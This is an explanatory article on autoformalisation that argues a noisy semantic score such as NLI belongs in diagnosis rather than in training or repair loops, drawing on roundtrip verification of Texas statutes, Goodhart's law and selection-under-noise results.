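# Diagnostic signals and optimisation targets: why a noisy measure of meaning should be kept out of training and repair

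## What is the difference between a diagnostic signal and an optimisation target?

Autoformalisation is the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal language that a machine can check. Researchers use it to turn textbook theorems into code for proof software and, more recently, statutes into logic. A large language model usually does the translating, and it can produce a formula that is grammatical and consistent with the system's other formulas but still gets the meaning of the text wrong. To catch such errors, a developer needs a score for how well the formula matches the text's meaning, and all the available scores are sometimes wrong. The developer can just read the score, or can also train and repair the system to raise it.

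Take a rule from the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code*. A driver who approaches a school bus that has stopped on the highway to pick up or drop off a student must stop before reaching it when the bus is operating its visual signal. With ∧ for "and" and → for "if … then", the duty looks roughly like this:

approaching ∧ bus stopped for a student ∧ signal on → must stop

Suppose a language model writes this instead:

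approaching ∧ bus stopped for a student → must stop

The formal rule no longer includes the signal, so a driver who passes a stopped bus with its signal off breaks that rule but not the statutory duty to stop.

Without a correct formula to compare against, a developer can try a roundtrip, translating the formula back into English and then translating that English into logic again. Here the English comes back as "a driver approaching a school bus stopped for a student must stop", and the second formula matches the first. A solver, the program that compares them, correctly reports that the two are logically equivalent. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes the general form of this failure, in which the first translation silently drops a condition, the later one reproduces the omission, and the check passes even though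 both formulas are wrong.

### What a machine can decide and what it can only estimate

The solver in this example is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which takes a set of formulas and looks for an interpretation, meaning an assignment of values to the symbols, that makes all of them true. To compare two formulas, a user gives it the statement that they differ. If no interpretation makes that statement true, the solver has proved the formulas equivalent, meaning that they agree in every possible situation. Otherwise it can return a counterexample. For the correct bus rule and the shortened one, a counterexample is a situation where a driver approaches, the bus has stopped for a student, the signal is off, and there is no duty to stop. This is compatible with the correct formula but violates the shortened one. In practice, nobody can run this comparison, because the system is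 translating the rule precisely because nobody has the correct formula.

Formal consistency means agreement that a solver or compiler has established, for example that two formulas are logically equivalent. A machine can decide it because both sides are formal objects with exact meanings. But a solver sometimes returns "unknown", and Amrollahi and colleagues count rules with that result as not proved equivalent.

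In mathematics, the usual formal check is the compiler of Lean, a proof assistant in which people write theorems and proofs as code. The compiler checks the syntax, the types (for example, whether a function that expects a real number receives one) and every step of any proof. A system that translates only the statement of a theorem writes "sorry" in place of the proof. Lean accepts this placeholder, so the statement can compile without a proof.

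Successful compilation shows little in that case. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) points out that code may compile even if it omits a hypothesis, changes a domain or strengthens the conclusion. The paper tested a translation agent, which could consult the compiler as it worked, on 227 university-level statements. The agent's output compiled for 87.2% of them, but only 57.7% also passed the paper's test of meaning. Human reviewers confirmed that 23.8 percentage points of this 29.5-point gap were real translation errors.

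Semantic fidelity is whether the formal text keeps the meaning of its source, which the compiler does not check. The source is in English, and there is no exact account of what English sentences mean for a machine to consult. A theorem may also have several faithful versions in Lean, so a mismatch with one of them does not prove that a translation is unfaithful. People do not always agree either. In one audit by Zhang and colleagues, three reviewers worked blind, and any two of them agreed on between 75.9% and 91.1% of cases. Semantic fidelity therefore has to be estimated.

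Natural language inference (NLI) offers one such estimate. An NLI model takes two sentences and gives the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. To compare a rule with its back-translation, a developer runs the model in both directions, because sentences with the same meaning entail each other. For the two versions of the bus rule, entailment holds in only one direction. A duty to stop for every bus that has stopped for a student entails a duty to stop for those with the signal on, but not vice versa. A perfect NLI model would therefore detect the dropped condition that the solver missed. Actual models can be misled by word overlap, as Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge, and these two sentences share nearly all their words.

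A developer can also use a language model as a judge. The model receives the source text, the formal text and a grading scheme, and returns a grade. Zhang and colleagues had two models from different companies grade each output from 0 to 10, and accepted an output if it compiled and both grades were at least 9.

Any such check can produce false alarms, where it rejects a correct output, and missed errors, where it accepts a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues compared their test with the majority view of three reviewers on 59 outputs from an outside system. The test accepted 46 outputs, of which the reviewers judged 2 wrong, and rejected 13, of which they judged 3 faithful. The sample is small, but it suggests that the test is strict, rejecting good translations more often than it accepts bad ones.

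Formal checks also produce both kinds of mistake when people use them as evidence about meaning. The shortened bus rule is an example of a missed error. A false alarm occurs when the first formula is right but the back-translation garbles it, so the second formula differs from the first.

### Five uses of a score

The true goal is what the designer wants, here a formal text with the same meaning as its source. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the true goal and is sometimes wrong. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives the examples of measuring test scores when people care about education and counting steps when they care about health.

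Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, go further and call any metric a proxy. They describe a case in which researchers looked for the entries in medical records that best predict a stroke and found accidental injuries and benign breast lumps near the top. The data contained billing codes rather than strokes themselves, so the model had largely picked out people who use health care a lot.

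The solver's verdict is a proxy in the same way. It is exact about the two formulas but can still mislead about the statute. An NLI score is unreliable even about the two sentences it compares.

A diagnostic signal is a score that someone reports but that does not change the output it scores. An optimisation target is a score that training, selection or repair is meant to raise. The same NLI score can be either, depending on how it is used. The common uses follow, roughly in order from the weakest effect on the output to the strongest.

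1. Reporting. The score goes into a table once the work is over, and every output stays as it was. Amrollahi and colleagues use NLI like this.
2. Choosing between finished systems. A developer scores several translators on the same texts and adopts the best. No system's output changes, but the score now affects which outputs people end up using.
3. Picking the best of several outputs. The system writes a number of candidates for each text and keeps the one with the highest score. In their survey of earlier work, Amrollahi and colleagues describe a 2024 system by Li and colleagues that chooses among candidate translations of a mathematical statement, partly by how closely each one's back-translation resembles the original.
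4. Gating a repair loop. A gate is a check that an output must pass before the loop may stop. Until it passes, the system keeps rewriting, often with an account of the failure in the prompt, or runs out of attempts. Logical equivalence is the gate in the roundtrip system of Amrollahi and colleagues.
5. Rewarding a model in training. The score changes the model itself, and so affects all its later outputs, including translations of texts that nobody has scored. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which writes proofs in Lean, learned from rewards based on the proof assistant's verdicts.

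Optimisation pressure, meaning how hard a process searches for high scores, generally increases along this list. One simple gauge is the number of candidates from which the best is taken. The order is approximate, because a repair loop with three attempts may search less than a selection among a thousand candidates. Choosing between finished systems is a borderline case, with little pressure if there are three systems and more if there are three hundred versions of one system.

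Training is a clear case of using a measure as a target. Thomas and Uminsky observe that deep learning does this by definition, because training a network means adjusting its parameters to reduce a cost function.

### Goodhart's law and two separate harms

The best-known warning about targets came from central banking. In the early 1970s, central banks began to steer the quantity of money to control inflation. There are several measures of money, and each country tended to target the one that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. In an encyclopedia entry reposted online as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

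Goodhart made the point at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, for which the Reserve Bank of Australia lists a paper by him on British monetary management. His law was that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He describes this as a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The wording most people now quote came later, in an anthropologist's study of audit in British universities. Strathern (1997) wrote in *‘Improving ratings’*, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was drawing on a chapter Keith Hoskin had published the year before.

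Amrollahi and colleagues apply the same caution to scores for meaning. Their repair loop uses only logical equivalence, and they apply NLI afterwards, for analysis, which they say "avoids optimizing for a noisy proxy while still providing a meaningful signal". The general thesis is that a noisy estimate of meaning should be used for diagnosis after the fact, not for training or repair. They present this as a design choice and did not test it by running the same system with NLI inside the loop. In their conclusion, they suggest adding NLI or a language-model check to the loop in future work.

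Two different harms could justify the advice. The first is loss of measurement, where the score no longer tracks the true goal. The second is loss of quality, where the output itself becomes worse by the true goal. Goodhart's and Strathern's sentences cover only loss of measurement. Goodhart describes a regularity that collapses and Strathern describes a measure that stops being a good one, but neither sentence implies that inflation rose or that teaching got worse.

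Suppose a developer has a system write a hundred translations of every traffic rule and keep the one with the highest NLI score. The highest-scoring translations may be those whose English versions happen to repeat the statute word for word. If such repetition is unrelated to whether the formula is right, the chosen formulas are on average as good as before. But nearly all of them now score close to the maximum, so the developer can no longer use the score to identify the bad ones.

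Suppose instead that formulas with fewer conditions translate back into smoother English, and that the NLI model gives smoother English higher scores. Selection then favours formulas like the one that lost its signal, and the translations get worse.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes overoptimisation as the point where further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful". *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes a similar distinction between a weak form, in which the correlation between proxy and goal shrinks to zero and optimisation becomes useless, and a strong form, in which the correlation turns negative and further optimisation does damage.

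Neth uses the term "proxy failure" for a loss of quality in which the true value eventually falls as a process maximises the proxy. In one of Neth's examples, a university department sets out to maximise its publication count. Research improves at first, but later the department floods journals with variations of the same paper. Neth also shows that proxy failure is not inevitable, because in some cases a single choice maximises both the proxy and the true value.

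Loss of measurement and loss of quality need different evidence. A researcher can find loss of measurement by comparing the score with human judgement before and after the score becomes a target. To find loss of quality, people have to judge the translations from both versions of the system without using the score. A developer who only wants good translations can tolerate loss of measurement as long as another gauge remains, but someone who relies on the score to find bad translations cannot, even if the average translation has improved.

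## How does a system repair its output without using its semantic score?

The system that Amrollahi and colleagues built for Texas statutes rewrites a translation until a solver proves that two formulas agree or three rounds have passed. The NLI score is used only afterwards. The solver cannot identify which translation is wrong, so a language model does this by comparing the meaning of the rules and formulas. Repair therefore still uses a noisy estimate of meaning, though not the NLI score.

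### Three translations and a proof

The system takes one English rule at a time and puts it through three translations. Formalisation turns the rule into a formula, back-translation turns that formula into English, and re-formalisation turns the new English into a second formula. Each translation is a separate call to a language model, with no memory of the other calls. Otherwise, the model might use the original rule during back-translation to restore a condition that the formula had lost, or copy the first formula during re-formalisation.

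All the calls share a schema, a fixed vocabulary of types and predicates in the solver's input language. It has close to 200 predicates, such as one that is true when a given vehicle is on a particular roadway at a particular time. Without a shared vocabulary, one formula might use "halted" and the other "stopped", and the solver would treat these as unrelated symbols. Amrollahi and colleagues sketched each schema by hand, had a language model extend it, and then edited the result. Models sometimes write formulas that break the grammar or the type rules, so the system allows up to five attempts to correct the syntax before it compares the formulas.

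The system uses Z3, an open-source SMT solver, and a rule passes if Z3 proves its two formulas equivalent. Each query takes less than a second, so the calls to language models take up nearly all the running time.

The comparison does not use the original English rule, which is why the shortened school-bus rule could pass. For the same reason, an error in the first formalisation cannot by itself make a rule fail. Even if the first formula is wrong, an accurate back-translation and re-formalisation would produce an equivalent formula, so a failure means that at least one of those two steps changed the meaning. A poor first formula can still contribute to a failure. When the schema lacks the predicate a rule needs, the model may pick a rough substitute, and the back-translation may describe it in words that lead to a different substitute the second time.

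### Finding and repairing the failed step

When a rule fails, the system calls a language model to diagnose the failure. This diagnoser receives the original rule, the first formula, the back-translation and the second formula, and the prompt states that Z3 found a difference. The diagnoser must compare the rule with the first formula, then the first formula with the back-translation, and name the earliest step that changed the meaning. If neither step changed it, the diagnoser names re-formalisation. It also writes a short explanation, which may refer only to the texts on either side of the step it named.

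A new call then repairs that step. The prompt contains the step's input, its faulty output and the explanation, with an instruction to change only what is necessary. Any later steps run again, because their input has changed:

- If formalisation failed, the system rewrites the first formula and repeats both later translations. With the diagnosis, the round takes four calls.
- If back-translation failed, it rewrites the English and repeats re-formalisation, which takes three calls.
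- If re-formalisation failed, it rewrites only the second formula, which takes two.

Z3 then compares the formulas again. The published algorithm ends after the third repair without checking its result, but the reported counts include rules that the third repair fixed, so the actual program must have checked that result too.

Amrollahi and colleagues trace one real rule from a run with the model Claude Opus 4.6. In their data, the rule forbids driving over an unprotected fire hose on a street unless the fire official in command consents. This is a shortened form of a section in the Texas Legislature's code, which also covers private driveways and applies only to hoses intended for use at a fire or alarm of fire. The first formula was roughly this:

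hose on roadway ∧ no consent → vehicle not on roadway

The back-translation was that a driver may not drive over a fire hose laid on a roadway without the fire department's consent. Re-formalisation then produced a different conclusion:

hose on roadway ∧ no consent → vehicle stopped

Z3 found that the formulas differ. For example, a vehicle parked on the roadway satisfies the second but violates the first. The diagnoser marked the formalisation and back-translation as correct and re-formalisation as the failed step. Its feedback was that the formula should keep the vehicle off the roadway instead of requiring it to stop. The repair call made that change, and the rule passed after one round.

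The formula that passed is still wrong. The rule forbids driving over the hose, but the formula, as the paper describes it, forbids being on the roadway at all. A driver who stops well short of the hose breaks the formula but not the rule. The back-translation also omits the condition that the hose be unprotected. The paper calls the back-translation a faithful paraphrase of the formula, so the formula presumably omits the condition too. The diagnoser began by comparing the rule with the first formula, and it accepted that formula. The solver could not detect either error because by then both formulas contained them.

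### The NLI score beside the loop

After repair ends, a separate model compares the original rule with the final back-translation. The model is BART-large, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people have labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. It has about 400 million parameters, which is small enough to run on a laptop.

E→ is the probability that the original rule entails the back-translation, and E← is the probability that the back-translation entails the original rule. E_min is the lower of the two. C_max is the higher of the two probabilities of contradiction, one for each direction. Amrollahi and colleagues then assign the first category in the following list whose condition holds.

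| Category | Condition |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | C_max ≥ 0.6 |
| Equivalent | E_min ≥ 0.7 and C_max < 0.2 |
| Strengthened | E→ ≥ 0.6 and E← < 0.4 |
| Weakened | E← ≥ 0.6 and E→ < 0.4 |
| Related | E_min ≥ 0.3 and C_max < 0.3 |
| Unrelated | none of the above |

As an invented example, suppose that E→ is 0.9, E← is 0.8 and both contradiction probabilities are 0.05. The pair is then Equivalent. If E← were 0.5, the pair would be Related, and at 0.3 it would be Strengthened.

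The names Strengthened and Weakened seem to be swapped. A back-translation is classed as Strengthened when the original rule entails it but not vice versa, which means it makes a weaker claim than the original. The shortened school-bus rule entails the statutory duty but not vice versa, so with a perfect NLI model it would be classed as Weakened, although a duty to stop for every bus that has stopped for a student is stricter than the real one.

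This apparent slip doesn't affect any formula, because no part of the repair loop uses the categories. The thresholds don't affect the formulas either. Amrollahi and colleagues point out that they change only how fine-grained the analysis is. If a rule had to be rated "Equivalent" to avoid repair, raising that category's threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 would change which rules the system rewrites.

The NLI model also compares only English with English and never receives a formula. A correct formula can therefore score poorly if its back-translation is clumsy, and a wrong formula can score well if the back-translation happens to restore what the formula lost.

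Amrollahi and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the NLI score out of the repair loop, a choice they label "Diagnostic, not supervisory". The score is noisy, and they wanted to test whether formulas that agree with each other also tend to keep the meaning of the rule, which requires a measure that the loop has not influenced. If the loop had kept rewriting until the NLI category was Equivalent, every passing rule would have been Equivalent by construction, and the comparison would have been worthless. They found more drift among failing rules than among passing ones.

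### How many rules did repair bring into agreement?

Amrollahi and colleagues tested the system on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code, on topics such as lane position, passing and speed, and 77 rules from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code, on hunting and fishing licences, seasons, equipment and protected species. They ran all the tests once with Claude Opus 4.6 and once with OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

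The experiment compared diagnosed repair with two simpler methods, each also limited to three rounds. The random-step method picks one of the three translations at random and rewrites it, with no diagnosis and therefore no explanation. Regeneration discards everything and starts again from the original rule. All the methods began from the same initial translations, so they differed only in how they treated the rules that failed. The table gives the number of rules that passed at the end.

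| Rules and model | No repair | Random step | Regeneration | Diagnosed repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude (150 rules) | 67 | 100 | 97 | 128 |
| Traffic, GPT (150 rules) | 92 | 118 | 127 | 124 |
| Wildlife, Claude (77 rules) | 48 | 60 | 63 | 66 |
| Wildlife, GPT (76 rules) | 51 | 59 | 65 | 60 |

GPT produced no usable first formula for one wildlife rule, which is why its total is 76.

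With Claude on traffic rules, diagnosed repair raised the share of rules that passed from 44.7% to 85.3%. It also needed the fewest model calls per repaired rule, at 7.21, compared with 12.27 for the random-step method and 19.90 for regeneration. With GPT, regeneration brought more rules into agreement than diagnosed repair on both sets, and diagnosed repair needed the most model calls per repaired rule.

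These counts come from single runs, so Amrollahi and colleagues later repeated every experiment twice. Diagnosed repair kept its large lead with Claude on traffic rules, where 125 and 132 rules passed, while neither simpler method got beyond 108. With Claude on wildlife rules, it no longer beat regeneration, and both averaged 66.5. With GPT on traffic rules, even the random-step method averaged 125, against 124 for diagnosed repair. The evidence for having the translating model also do the diagnosis therefore comes mainly from one of the four combinations, plus lower cost with Claude on wildlife rules.

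The gains also shrank from round to round. With Claude on traffic rules, diagnosed repair fixed 34 rules in the first round, 18 in the second and 9 in the third. Of the 22 that still failed, about 14 needed a distinction that the schema could not express. For example, one concerned the ends of a safety zone, but the schema had only a general predicate for distance. In about five, each repair was correct in itself but disrupted the next step. In about three, the diagnoser flagged the same step every time and the repair reintroduced a variant of the same error. Amrollahi and colleagues conclude that extra rounds alone would probably not help.

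The pass rate can rise more than the translations improve. If the system repairs the back-translation or the second formula, the first formula stays as it was, as happened with the fire hose. Of Claude's 163 repair attempts on traffic rules, 123 were of this kind. Much of the rise to 85.3% may therefore reflect fewer false alarms, where the first formula was acceptable and a later step had garbled it. Removing false alarms helps people who rely on the check, but it doesn't correct bad formulas.

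### How complete is the separation?

*claimcheck* (2026), which studies whether formal specifications match their requirements, says that the solver decides whether the formulas agree and that the model is there "only to diagnose which step failed". This is accurate, but the diagnosis is a large exception. To check a formalisation, the model has to judge whether an English sentence and a formula mean the same thing. This judgement of semantic fidelity is as open to error as any other, and it determines what the system rewrites. The model's explanation then goes into the repair prompt, where it serves as an instruction.

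The diagnoser cannot make a failing rule pass, because only Z3's proof ends the loop with a success. It therefore cannot approve a formula by overrating it, as a judge that controlled the gate could. The diagnoser also never receives rules that passed at the start.

A mistaken judgement of meaning by the diagnoser can still change the output and pass the formal check. If the diagnoser misreads the statute, it may fault a correct first formula, and the repair call may then replace that formula with a wrong one. If the next two translations reproduce the wrong formula accurately, Z3 will prove the wrong formula and its reproduction equivalent. The pass rates cannot show how often this happens, because such a rule counts as a success.

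Re-formalisation is useful as a test because the model doing it has not seen the first formula. The diagnoser sees both formulas, however, so its explanation can pass on wording from the first. In the fire-hose case, the explanation obeyed the rule about which texts it could mention, but it gave the exact expression that the second formula should use, and that expression was already in the first formula. The English sentence was about driving over a hose, and "not on the roadway" is not an obvious way to express that, so the diagnoser probably took the wording from the first formula. Agreement after such a repair is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent translations.

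Formal equivalence is also an optimisation target in this system, since the loop rewrites texts to reach it. Amrollahi and colleagues therefore still optimised for a proxy, though not for the NLI score. The proxy they chose is exact about the two formulas, and they limited the optimisation to at most three attempts per rule.

The two simpler methods come closer to separating repair completely from the semantic score. They also stop when Z3 proves equivalence, but they don't use a model to judge whether a rule and a formula match. For Claude on traffic rules, about 30 fewer rules passed without that judgement. In the other three combinations, at least one of the simpler methods did about as well as diagnosed repair, once the repeated runs are taken into account.

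### What happened when the diagnosis was unreliable?

As the diagnoser, GPT attributed the failure to formalisation in 83% of rounds on traffic rules and 97% on wildlife rules. Claude, diagnosing its own translations, named formalisation in 25% and 32% of rounds respectively, and re-formalisation in 55% and 60%.

Amrollahi and colleagues argue that GPT's pattern comes from the diagnoser rather than the data, because the random-step method chose the three steps about equally often. This is weak evidence, because random choices would be roughly even wherever the errors were. A later experiment provides better evidence. Claude diagnosed failures in GPT's translations and named formalisation in 48% of rounds on traffic rules and 45% on wildlife rules, far less often than GPT had.

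*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends comparing any method for locating errors with rules that ignore the content, such as always naming the first step. On wildlife rules, GPT's answers were nearly identical to those produced by always naming the first step. Locating errors is hard in other settings too. The best method tested in *BLADE* (2026) was right 57.6% of the time on average when finding the step where a group of cooperating language models went wrong.

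GPT's tendency to identify formalisation as the faulty step increased the number of calls. Each time it did so, the system rewrote the first formula and repeated both later translations, so diagnosed repair became much like regeneration with an extra call for the diagnosis. On traffic rules, diagnosed repair used 466 calls to repair 32 rules, whereas the random-step method used 254 calls to repair 26. On wildlife rules, diagnosed repair used 26.44 calls per repaired rule.

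It also meant that GPT rewrote the first formula in 105 of 126 rounds on traffic rules, far more often than Claude did. A rewrite based on a mistaken diagnosis could damage a correct translation. The NLI scores show no clear sign of such damage, since drift among passing rules was about as common as under the simpler methods, but this evidence is indirect.

Amrollahi and colleagues considered two explanations for why GPT usually named formalisation as the faulty step. The prompt told GPT to examine formalisation first and stop at the first mismatch, which might have encouraged that answer, or GPT might favour it whatever the prompt. To find out, they removed the instruction about order, asked GPT to consider all three steps together, and repeated the diagnosis on the same failing rules. The share of answers that named formalisation fell from 85% to 9% on traffic rules and from 96% to 16%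 on wildlife rules.

They conclude that the prompt explains most of the pattern, and the size of the change supports this: GPT now named re-formalisation in 74% of traffic cases and 64% of wildlife cases. But the test does not show that the new answers were right, because it repeated only the diagnosis, without the repairs that would follow from it. Such a large shift on unchanged material is also a reason to distrust the diagnoser. Claude's diagnosis is not a secure standard for comparison either, since a human annotator agreed with it in only 7 of 11 cases.

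In the other experiment, Claude replaced GPT as the diagnoser, while GPT still did the translations and repairs. The number of passing rules rose from 124 to 136 on traffic and from 60 to 72 on wildlife. Calls per repaired rule fell from 14.56 to 7.86 on traffic and from 26.44 to 6.05 on wildlife. No other combination had a higher pass rate on either set of rules.

Amrollahi and colleagues infer that the bottleneck was the diagnosis, not the translations or the repairs. The experiment does not show which part of the diagnosis mattered, because Claude both chose the step and wrote the explanation that GPT followed. Changing only the model that judges meaning led to 12 more passing rules in each set, so the semantic signal inside the loop considerably affects the result even though it does not control the gate.

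Their suggestions for future work would add more such signals to the loop. Because about 16% of passing rules still showed drift, they propose a richer schema and "integration of semantic checks into the repair loop". They also mention giving the diagnoser the solver's counterexamples. The prompt currently includes only the fact that the formulas differ, while a counterexample such as the parked vehicle would give a situation where they disagree. The counterexample would be exact, but it would not show which formula is right.

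Adding NLI to the loop would be a bigger change, because the system would then search for back-translations with high NLI scores. The developer would need another measure, such as human review, to find out whether the underlying formulas had improved.

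## Why would a noisy score fail once it is optimised?

A noisy score can still be safe to optimise. If its errors are unrelated to quality and very large errors are rare enough, picking the highest-scoring output improves the result on average, although the score exaggerates the improvement. Optimisation does damage when very large errors are fairly common, or when errors raise the scores of a particular kind of bad output. The NLI score in the roundtrip system is mainly vulnerable to the second problem, because changes to the English alone can raise it.

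### Picking the best of 100 candidates

Write the score S of an output as its true value V plus an error X:

S = V + X

Suppose that V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The variances of independent quantities add, so S has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 100 candidates has an expected score of 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55.

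Value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average they also contribute equally to a high score. The winner's expected true value is half of 3.55, or about 1.77. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule, which for variables with mean 0 is

expected V for a given S = S × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

where Var stands for variance. If the error had three times the variance of the true value, the winner's true value would be only a quarter of its score.

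A candidate picked at random has an expected true value of 0, so selection is well worth doing even though half the variance of this score is noise. A developer who could observe the true values directly would reach 2.51. With more candidates the result keeps improving, but more and more slowly:

| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
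| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The score also becomes less useful for telling the selected outputs apart, even though their quality does not fall. Its correlation with the true value is 0.71 across all candidates, but about 0.30 among the top 1% by score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that when errors are normally distributed, this correlation approaches zero extremely slowly as selection becomes stricter.

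Independent, light-tailed noise is therefore no reason to forbid optimisation. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that with independent normal errors, adding candidates never lowers the expected true value of the highest-scoring one, for any distribution of bounded true values. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if true values have no upper limit, the true value reached by optimisation can even grow without bound under such errors.

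### When enormous errors are fairly common

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a threshold falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the threshold rises. For a normal distribution, doubling the threshold from three to six standard deviations divides the chance by more than a million. For a power law, which has a heavy tail, doubling a high threshold divides the chance by a fixed number, which can be as small as six.

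If errors are normally distributed, a very high score most likely comes from a good output whose error also happened to raise its score, whereas if errors follow a power law, it most likely comes from one extremely large error. An error like that can happen to any output, good or bad, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of the output's true value.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang work this out for true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, whose tails are on the border between light and heavy, stricter selection raises the average true value up to a plateau. Beyond that point, the score and the true value are uncorrelated among the selected outputs. This is the weak form of Goodhart's law, where more optimisation doesn't help but does no harm.

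With power-law errors, the average true value of the selected outputs first rises as the threshold increases, then falls back to 0.5, the average without any selection. As it falls, the correlation between score and true value among the selected outputs becomes negative, as in the strong form. A bad output needs a bigger error than a good one to pass the threshold, and under a power law, outputs that need bigger errors also tend to pass it by a wider margin. Bad outputs are therefore overrepresented among the highest scores.

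If a score's errors follow a power law, even an excellent score is safe only for mild selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with a correlation of 0.9 between score and true value, selecting fewer than the top 49% of candidates can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures would be far too pessimistic for normally distributed errors.

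Heavy-tailed errors do less harm if the true values have an even heavier tail, because the highest scores then come from outputs with exceptional true values. Semantic fidelity cannot have such a tail, because a formula can be at most completely faithful.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that error and true value are independent. They distinguish four outcomes of ever stricter selection:

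| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The score stays correlated with the true value, which reaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation goes to zero, but the true value still reaches its maximum |
| Weak | The true value stays below its maximum |
| Strong | The true value falls to its minimum |

In this table, "strong" means a worse outcome than it does in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's 2024 paper. They class a true value that falls back to its unselected average as strong, but here it counts only as weak.

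When the true value and the error are jointly normal, Majka and El-Mhamdi find the benign outcome whenever the true value has a larger variance than the error, even if the two are correlated. Under their formula for the selected true value, selection can do harm only if the score was negatively correlated with the true value before selection, and no sensible developer would adopt such a score.

Their example of a strong outcome combines a light-tailed true value with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large where the true value is small. Strict selection then drives the true value to zero, its minimum. This happens faster when the error has a lighter tail, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest. Light tails are therefore not enough for safety if the error depends on the true value.

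Kwa and colleagues examined how heavy the tails are in real scores from reward models, which are trained to predict how much people will like a language model's answer. They scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 strings written by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. They take this as a sign that the errors are light-tailed too, but they doubt that the errors are independent of quality.

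An NLI score is a probability, so it can never exceed 1, and one extreme value cannot dominate an average. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the worst outcome they describe in training. A bound helps much less with selection. Picking the best of several candidates depends only on their order, as Gui and colleagues point out, and squeezing the scores into the range 0 to 1 leaves that order unchanged. Whether selection works depends on how many of the top-ranked outputs are bad.

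### When the errors favour bad outputs

Normally distributed errors can also do harm if they are more spread out for bad outputs than for good ones. Suppose that half of all outputs are good, with scores that average 1 and have a standard deviation of 1. The other half are bad, with scores that average 0 and have a standard deviation of 2. A random good output outscores a random bad one 67% of the time, and 62% of outputs that score above 1 are good. But about 75% of outputs that score above 3 are bad, as are about 94% of those above 4. Roughly one output in 22 scores above 3, so picking the highest-scoring of a few dozen would usually return a bad one.

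Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if a score's errors are normally distributed and their variance is largest at some level of true value, unlimited selection on that score ends there, even if that level is worse than a random pick. In one of their simulations, this kind of selection backfired even though the score ranked outputs with an accuracy of 0.828, so a developer who checked only the accuracy would have had no warning.

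A blind spot is a more concrete version of the same problem. It is a flaw that a score fails to penalise or even rewards. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 has a flaw that gives it the top score. With N candidates, the chance that at least one has the flaw, and therefore wins, is

1 − 0.999^N

If one output in 1,000 has a flaw that earns it the top score, the chance that a set of candidates contains such an output is 0.8% for 8 candidates, 9.5% for 100, and 63% for 1,000. A developer who checks the score against human judgement on 100 random outputs will probably miss the flaw, but if they then repeatedly pick the best of 1,000, most of the selected outputs will have it. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from about the top 1% of outputs by score half the time, so an evaluation that averages over all outputs mostly measures outputs that would not be selected.

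A score that passes a test may still fail when it is used to choose among more candidates. In simulations by Gui and colleagues with up to 512 candidates, true values eventually declined under the heavier-tailed errors. Under a milder heavy-tailed error they were still rising at 512, although in theory they must eventually fall.

### How repeated sampling weakens a check

A check that only accepts or rejects has a similar weakness. In *FormaRL*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained models to translate mathematical statements into Lean. They used a language model as a consistency check to decide whether each translation matched the original statement. To measure the check's specificity, the share of spoiled translations it rejects, they had a language model spoil translations by adding, removing or altering conditions or conclusions.

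With the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the checker, specificity was 92.22% on miniF2F, a set of school and competition problems, and 79.68% on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems. Huang and colleagues warn that with eight samples per problem it could drop to 52.31% and 16.25%. These figures are the original ones raised to the eighth power. If the checker has a 79.68% chance of rejecting each wrong ProofNet translation, and its eight decisions are independent, it rejects all eight with probability 0.7968^8, or 16.25%. When all eight translations are wrong, at least one would therefore get through about 84% of the time.

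By the same calculation, the specificity of DeepSeek-V3, the stronger checker in most of their training runs, falls from 98.57% to 89.1% on miniF2F and from 93.53% to 58.6% on ProofNet.

The assumption of independence probably makes these numbers too low. Eight translations of one problem by the same model often share a mistake, and a check that catches it in one translation will tend to catch it in the others. But errors introduced deliberately may be easier to catch than natural ones, in which case the starting figures are too high.

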